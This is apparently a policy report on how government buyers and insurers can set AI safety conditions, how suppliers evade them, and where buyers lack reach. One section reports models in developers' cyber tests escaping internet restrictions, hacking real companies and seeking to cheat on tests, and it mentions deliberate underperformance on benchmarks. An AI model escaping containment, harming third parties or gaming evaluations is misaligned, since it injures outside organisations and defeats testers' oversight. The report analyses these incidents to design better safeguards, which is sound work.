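A supplier that knows the test can prepare only for that test, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. An AI developer could train a model on the known questions, or give the tester a version with stronger filters than customers get. Tillipman expects developers to game a frontier benchmark almost immediately if its prompts and scoring rules become public.

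The remedy is the one suggested for health-record certificates: secret questions that change often, plus unannounced tests of the version on sale. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions in its logs, so the tester should run the model on government machines or use an account that looks like any other customer's.

### A separate version for the government

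A supplier can meet a condition in full for the government without changing anything for anyone else, as many cloud companies did under FedRAMP. The government gets what it paid for, so this is evasion only if the government also hoped to protect other people.

Buyers sometimes cause the split between government and commercial versions. GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of improvements that a contractor made for it. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, from a trade association of federal suppliers, pointed out that a contractor that found a way to make AI safer during government work could not use it in its commercial products. A buyer that wants its safety conditions to improve commercial products too should let suppliers reuse what they learn. It should also attach its condition to something that all versions share.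 If the government and commercial products come from the same base model, one test of that model covers both.

### Selling through a reseller

A company that resells a model can sign terms that the model's developer has never seen. In August the same trade association, now called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that resellers often lack the "technical access or contractual leverage" to make a developer comply. It asked for protection from liability when the developer refuses to cooperate (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

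Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to GSA's AI clause for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that the clause should not bind the publisher of an open model that never receives government data. Each argument is reasonable alone, but if GSA had accepted both in full, nobody would have been responsible for some models.

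The October text comes close to that result, because it requires only "best efforts" at vetting from the main contractor and does not cover developers that do not handle the data. Baker Botts noted that under the March draft, a whistleblower would sue the company that holds the contract, not the one that controls the technology.

One remedy is a single public file for each model. Some participants in the GovAI study suggested standard factsheet entries for common models because "everyone is using GPT". A developer could file its test results once with GSA, and agencies could refuse any product built on a model without a file. A reseller cannot force a developer to run tests, but it can choose a model whose developer has run them.

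### Leaving the market

Some suppliers refuse a condition and risk losing the sale, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term. Technology companies warned GSA in August that they might look for government work outside GSA contracts. That threat is easy to make, and Tillipman observes that contractors rarely walk away from the government and usually fight over the terms instead.

The threat is more credible when other agencies buy on easier terms. The best countermeasure is to impose the same condition across the government and keep the cost of meeting it below the profit at stake. GSA may not be able to impose a government-wide condition alone. Palantir argued that the agency has no independent authority to make such a rule, a question that a statute would settle.

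### What industry changed in the GSA clause

GSA published its June draft to gather comments before deciding how to proceed, and received more than 75. The table compares some of the requests made in both rounds with the October text:

| Request | Who made it | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt safety filters from the ban on refusals | Coalition, March | GSA dropped the whole ban |
| Judge foreign AI by who controls the model | Coalition, March | Largely accepted |
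| Exclude AI that contractors use only internally | Coalition, both rounds | Accepted, with some discretion for officials |
| Protect technology that a contractor develops independently after signing | Coalition, August | Accepted |
| Bind subcontractors only if they handle government data | Nvidia, August | Accepted |
| Show contractors the government's test criteria | Coalition, March | The government still chooses what to test |
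| Exclude AI features inside commercial products | Coalition, August | Rejected where AI is a material feature |
| Override only those commercial terms that affect government data | Coalition, August | Rejected |
| Withdraw the clause | Palantir, August | Rejected |

The pattern suggests considerable industry influence, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also reports that the final language includes changes that industry groups wanted. This does not prove that industry comments caused each change, because others asked for changes too. Four civil-society groups, including EFF, objected to the unbiased-AI terms, which GSA cut back. Tillipman proposed a test for when records of an agency's AI use deserve protection, and Will reports that the final definition uses nearly the same questions.

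Industry answers the charge of capture by saying that its comments remove terms nobody could meet, and the clause provides good examples. Baker Botts describes a typical AI system with an American model, training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan. A strict ban on foreign components could have left agencies with almost nothing to buy. The ban on refusals threatened filters that block instructions for making weapons, so the companies' objection to it also served the public.

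The change to the notice period is harder to defend. The March draft required 30 days' notice before a material change to a model. The coalition objected that a contractor using another company's model cannot predict when that model will be updated, which is true of a reseller but not of a developer that sells its own model. The October text keeps only the seven-day notice of harmful changes, which can arrive after agencies already have the new version. GSA could have kept the advance notice for developers and asked resellers to pass on whatever notice they received.

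Suppliers will have more opportunities to shape the rules because the government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main purchasing rulebook, and has invited industry to help. FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026), a commentary by the head of a technology industry group, urges companies to accept. Officials need the companies' expertise, but companies have money at stake in each clause, and members of the public who would benefit from a stricter clause rarely know about it.

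### From 90 days to 30

Anyone can compare the public comments on GSA's clause with the result, but the June order on frontier models changed through private phone calls. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the May draft would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony on 21 May when President Trump postponed it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him to object, and so had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models.

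Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that allowed up to 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, had indicated that they supported the 90-day draft.

There was a case for a shorter period. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) defended the draft but accepted that a 90-day wait would hurt a developer in a race, and doubted that CAISI could review every model in the queue. If a 30-day delay cost Anthropic $140 million in profit, as guessed earlier, a 90-day delay would cost $420 million, which few companies would volunteer to lose. But testers lost up to 60 days with each model, and the calls left no public record showing whether anyone asked how long a proper test takes.

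*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg later proposed the White House safety accord of September and circulated a draft, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the one-page text. If an agency makes the accord's outside audits a condition of sale, it should write its own definition of an audit so that it does not enforce terms that suppliers helped to draft.

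### Assessors who need the work

Suppliers can also weaken a condition after it takes effect by influencing the people who check compliance. Most private auditors, like FedRAMP's assessors, depend on the company they examine to hire them again.

Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years. A failing report puts $2.5 million at risk. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make honest reporting more profitable. Few assessment firms could pay that much.

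A common fund would reduce assessors' incentive to please developers. Each developer would pay into it, an official would assign assessors at random, and assessors would receive the same fee whatever they concluded. Some pressure would remain, because assessors might hope for consulting work or jobs at the developers. Developers would also have a reason to lobby whoever ran the fund.

### Buyers who cannot leave

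A buyer that depends on one product will hesitate to enforce its own terms, as the government did with Microsoft's GCC High. In its March comments, the coalition warned that agencies might build AI so deeply into their work that replacing it would be very expensive, and objected that suppliers could have to pay for the replacement. In October GSA capped the supplier's share of that cost at 25% of the order's value. If an agency has a $2 million order and replacing the system costs $3 million, the supplier pays at most $500,000 and the agency pays at least $2.5 million. The cap is fair to a supplier that cannot control how an agency uses its product, but it weakens the agency's threat to end the contract.

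Agencies can protect themselves against dependence on one provider by keeping a second model in regular use. In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, signed a letter recommending open-weight models for the same purpose. Nvidia has an interest in this advice because it sells chips that run these models. An agency that holds a copy of the weights can keep using the model whatever its maker decides. But open-weight models would miss the government's security reviews, which White House officials said in August would cover only closed models, at least for now.

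### Should the tests be secret?

The June order relies on a classified benchmark, so developers will find it hard to prepare for the questions and cannot check whether the government applied the standard correctly. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that an opaque benchmark lets officials favor some developers over others. The coalition similarly complained that GSA's tests were a "black box".

Secrecy can also hide regulatory capture. If officials raised the benchmark's threshold after a call from a developer, fewer models would qualify for special handling, and the public would not know why.

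Officials could keep the test questions secret but publish the abilities they test and the threshold score, as an exam board publishes its syllabus but not the paper. They could also show each developer its own results. Publishing the threshold would help a developer that wanted its model to score just below it, so testers would need to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. GSA's June draft had a compromise on bias. According to Crowell & Moring, the government had to explain the basis for its decision, under confidentiality protections, before ending a contract, so that the supplier could fix the problem.

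### What each countermeasure would catch

The main countermeasures differ in cost and in the kind of evasion they would expose:

| Countermeasure | Cost | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the buyer | High, because each major version needs specialists and computing power | Preparation for a known test, weak safeguards | Poor practices inside the developer |
| Random audits | Moderate, because only some suppliers face one each year | False or empty attestations | Well-hidden problems, changes after the audit |
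| Assessors paid from a common fund | Assessment fees plus administration | Lenient reports | Facts that a supplier hides from an honest assessor |
| False Claims Act suits | Low until a case begins | Lies that insiders know about | Vague promises, companies that promised nothing |

Random audits and lawsuits work best together. In the earlier example, a supplier could earn $120 million a year honestly by making a separate version, or $200 million by cheating, minus any penalty. With a $400 million penalty, cheating earns less than complying once the chance of detection passes 20%. The buyer would have to audit at least one supplier in five each year if audits always found the problem, or two in five if they found it half the time.

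The False Claims Act allows triple damages. If a court treated the whole $400 million of yearly sales as the government's loss, the supplier would owe $1.2 billion, and a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter a false claim. Whistleblowers raise that chance at little cost to the buyer. They filed 1,297 cases across all industries in fiscal year 2025, according to Baker Botts. But suits take years, and a model that helps someone make a weapon could cause harm long before a settlement. Testing costs the buyer more but can find a fault before an agency starts using the product.

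These checks would not stop a supplier from leaving the market, selling the government a separate version or working through a reseller, because none of these moves requires lying. Preventing them requires changing what the condition covers. For an agency with little money, the best first step is to ask for a few specific, factual statements about testing. These cost almost nothing to request, and auditors and whistleblowers can disprove them if they are false.

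## Which AI risks do buyers and payers fail to reach?

Buyers, payers and insurers can influence a developer when they pay for its model or share its risks. But serious harm can happen earlier, while the developer is still training or testing the model, or later, when people with no contract have a copy.

### From training to copying

The table rates how much influence each kind of payer now has at each stage of a frontier model's life. "Copying" includes both the theft and the deliberate publication of a model's weights.

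| Stage | Government buyer | Health-care payer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak: contracts limit training on agency data, but not the abilities a model may gain | None: Medicare pays for care, not for building models | Weak: an insurer that covers corrupted training data may ask where the data came from |
| Testing before release | Weak: developers may give the government early access but need not | None: the tests involve no patients | Weak: a policy might pay for a break-in, but no published policy says how to run tests |
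| Use inside the developer | Almost none: GSA's clause normally leaves out internal use | None: no hospital buys or bills for this use | Weak: policy limits are small, so the developer bears most of a large loss |
| Release | Some: an agency can refuse an untested model but cannot stop its release to others | Weak: hospital rules do not ask whether anyone tested the model | Weak: a developer can release a model without insurance |
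| Use by customers | Strong for agencies' own use, through rights to test and suspend; none for other customers | Some: hospitals answer for errors in care, but developers do not | Some: specialist insurers test finished products |
| Copying by others | Weak: FedRAMP helps protect the copy that serves agencies, not research copies | None: privacy rules protect patients' records, not model weights | Weak: a cyber insurer can require good security, but a payout cannot retrieve a stolen copy |

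Insurers could in principle address risks at every stage of a model's development and use, because a liability policy can cover a company's conduct as well as its products. Government buyers would have to write broader contracts to do the same.

### Break-ins during the developers' own tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by hiding a piece of information on a practice system and telling the model to break in and find it. They usually turn off the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model itself can do. In 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems during these exercises.

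The most serious case began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a July test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated without permission and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

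Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

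In July Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on faulty test arrangements. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

An error by a testing partner also gave a Meta model internet access, and the model hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the outside firm Irregular ran the tests, and that the same security issues had led to incidents with other developers' models. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real.

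### Which condition could have applied?

GSA's AI clause took effect after these incidents, but it would not have covered them because it applies to products that handle government data, and these were tests on fictional targets. The clause's seven-day notice covers weaker safeguards in the product an agency uses, not in a test copy. The June order's voluntary review would probably have missed OpenAI's research model too, because developers have little reason to submit a model they do not plan to release.

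A better condition would regulate the tests themselves. Anthropic says it could have helped to check every route to the internet before a test starts and to monitor the logs while it runs. An agency could require both of any developer that sells to it. Checking the routes would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's models found their own way out of a restricted environment, so monitoring would have mattered more in OpenAI's case.

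A duty to report break-ins would not be enough by itself. Even if Anthropic had promised to report within 72 hours of discovery, it would not have reported the January incident until August. Developers would also need a duty to search their records regularly.

Outside testers need safety conditions too. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A contract could name the person who must confirm that the test system is sealed. Several developers used Irregular, so if one customer had insisted on better checks there, the others' tests might have been safer too.

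Government laboratories can make similar mistakes. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An agency that requires tests for dangerous abilities before it will buy a model will cause more testing with the safeguards off, so it should also specify how testers must contain the model.

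An insurer could impose the same precautions, but only if it expected to pay for a break-in. Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, doubts that ordinary cyber policies clearly cover what happened. Most define a covered attack as one carried out by an unauthorised person or by malicious code that a person used. They also don't specify whether the developer is liable when an AI agent acts without instructions. Burns & Wilcox, an insurance broker, says that cyber and technology liability policies may cover losses involving AI, though it has a commercial interest in selling them.

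Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed a claim when Rosanes wrote. Uncertainty about coverage weakens the incentive to inspect, since an insurer gains nothing by preventing a loss it thinks its policy doesn't cover. A policy that explicitly covered escapes from tests would give the insurer a reason to send an engineer, as boiler insurers did.

### Models and customers outside the contract

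Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model if someone later finds that it helps with biological weapons. An agency can refuse to use an untested open-weight model, but everyone else can still download it. The developer also loses little revenue from the refusal if it was giving the model away.

Contractors also resist passing conditions back to publishers of open-weight models. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, told GSA that the flow-down duties in GSA's June draft were unworkable for these developers. GSA's final text does not cover publishers whose models run on an agency's own machines, because those publishers never handle government data.

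Excluding open models from federal purchasing would not help much either. Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia had major objections to this possibility, Will reports. Agencies would lose products that they can run without depending on a supplier, and the models would still be on the internet. This gap in buyers' reach may soon matter more, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the models in its July incident.

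The US government can't use the loss of federal sales to pressure foreign developers that sell it nothing. If it bars a Chinese developer from its contracts, it protects its own data but can't use those contracts to ask for safety tests. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

Consumers have money at stake but no one to bargain for them. Someone who pays $20 a month can withhold only $240 a year, and must accept the developer's standard terms or go elsewhere. Consumers may benefit from safety conditions that larger buyers set if the developer tests one base model for everyone. A public rating, like the crash-test results that car insurers pay for, would help them compare products. It would do little for strangers whom a model harms, because they are not choosing a product.

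### Harm beyond any penalty

Contract penalties depend on the size of the contract, so they may be far smaller than the losses from a catastrophe. OpenAI's reported $300 million of AI insurance would cover 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. Trout thinks the case for insurance is strongest for accidents that hurt third parties, but the largest of these are also the hardest to insure.

Investors could supply some of the missing money by buying *catastrophe bonds*, on which they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI incidents could prompt a market in such bonds, but warn that the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses. The bonds would help to compensate victims, but would make developers safer only if the bonds' cost depended on each developer's precautions.

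If an engineered pathogen killed millions of people, survivors might get some compensation, but money could not bring back the dead, and insurers might become insolvent at the same time. For such risks, a condition has to stop the dangerous conduct before it causes harm.

### Ways to widen the reach

A supplier can refuse a purchaser's condition and lose only that buyer's business. If refusing also cuts the supplier off from other customers or from things it needs to operate, the condition works much like a direct mandate. This distinction helps sort proposals for wider conditions.

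An agency could set conditions on the whole company, as the equal employment order did, by requiring a developer to contain and monitor all its dangerous-ability tests, including tests of models it will never sell. Such a term would have applied to OpenAI's research model. These precautions would probably burden a developer much less than the two-week pause in training that Rosanes says OpenAI used to secure its research systems.

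The developer could still refuse and give up its government sales, so this is a genuine purchaser condition. Courts would accept it more readily if Congress put it in a statute. It would not reach open-weight publishers or foreign developers without government contracts.

Frontier developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and many rent them from cloud companies. The government could require its cloud suppliers not to rent large amounts of computing power to any developer that refuses safety tests. This condition would apply during training and would cover some foreign developers.

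But a developer that had never sought a government contract could lose access to the computers it needs. For that developer, the rule would in effect be a direct mandate enforced by cloud companies. Google both rents out computing power and trains its own models, so it would be enforcing the rule against its competitors. A developer with its own data centres could avoid the rule unless it also covered chip sales.

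The government probably buys too few AI chips to set terms for a chipmaker's other customers. It could instead require a licence for each large sale, but that would be a direct mandate from the start. Neither approach would affect model weights that people have already downloaded.

Buyers can gain bargaining power without a new law by acting together. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales are about $67 billion a year. Suppose that states, banks and hospitals responsible for a fifth of those sales all required the same test. At a 50% margin, $6.7 billion of yearly profit would depend on it, compared with the $250 million that Anthropic might have expected from public-sector customers. The test would be worth accepting even if it delayed two releases a year by 30 days, at a cost of $140 million per delay.

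Such an alliance would be hard to form because each bank would benefit from a safer model even if it left the bargaining to others, and because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to boycott a supplier. Public bodies can cooperate more easily, as the GovAI Coalition has done with its shared forms. Unlike a rule for cloud companies, a joint condition is voluntary for the developer as long as other customers will buy without it.

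A law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes would be a direct mandate, although insurers would write many of the detailed conditions. It could apply to internal testing if the required policy covered accidents during that testing.

### Do weak conditions delay stronger law?

Weak purchasing conditions could make a stronger law less likely. A legislator who sees a safety clause in federal contracts may think the problem is under control, and companies can argue that new rules would duplicate the clause. Tomei and colleagues note that critics already call AI regulation anti-competitive and bad for growth. Companies that share those criticisms have an obvious reason to argue that a mild purchasing condition is enough.

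Weak checks can last for years, as self-certification did under Energy Star and the Pentagon's security rules. But neither case shows that Congress would have passed something stronger if the weak check hadn't existed.

Supporters of purchasing conditions reply that these conditions produce the tests a later law will need. The best evidence comes from car safety, where most of the first mandatory standards drew on the government's purchasing rules. Those rules did not delay the law, which Congress passed in the same month they took effect. But Congress was already under strong public pressure to act, so the rules may have improved the law without making it more likely.

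AI needs this kind of groundwork. After the break-ins, Anthropic added to its pre-release tests an exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A buyer could pay for similar tests of every developer's models and publish the methods, so that legislators could decide what result to require. The classified benchmark in the June order is much less useful for this, because outsiders cannot examine or improve it.

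The reply is therefore strongest for conditions that produce public tests and leave legislators free to go further. Weak rules are more dangerous when they legally block stronger ones, as the federal draft would by overriding state frontier safety laws for three years. A purchasing condition does not block stronger laws unless Congress adds a provision that does.

Requiring outside investigations is a good place to start. OpenAI let the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research examine its incident, and METR took no payment for the work. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. Both companies did this voluntarily, but METR wants independent investigations to be mandatory, according to Rosanes. Agencies could require such access in their next contracts, and Congress could later extend the requirement to developers that don't sell to agencies.
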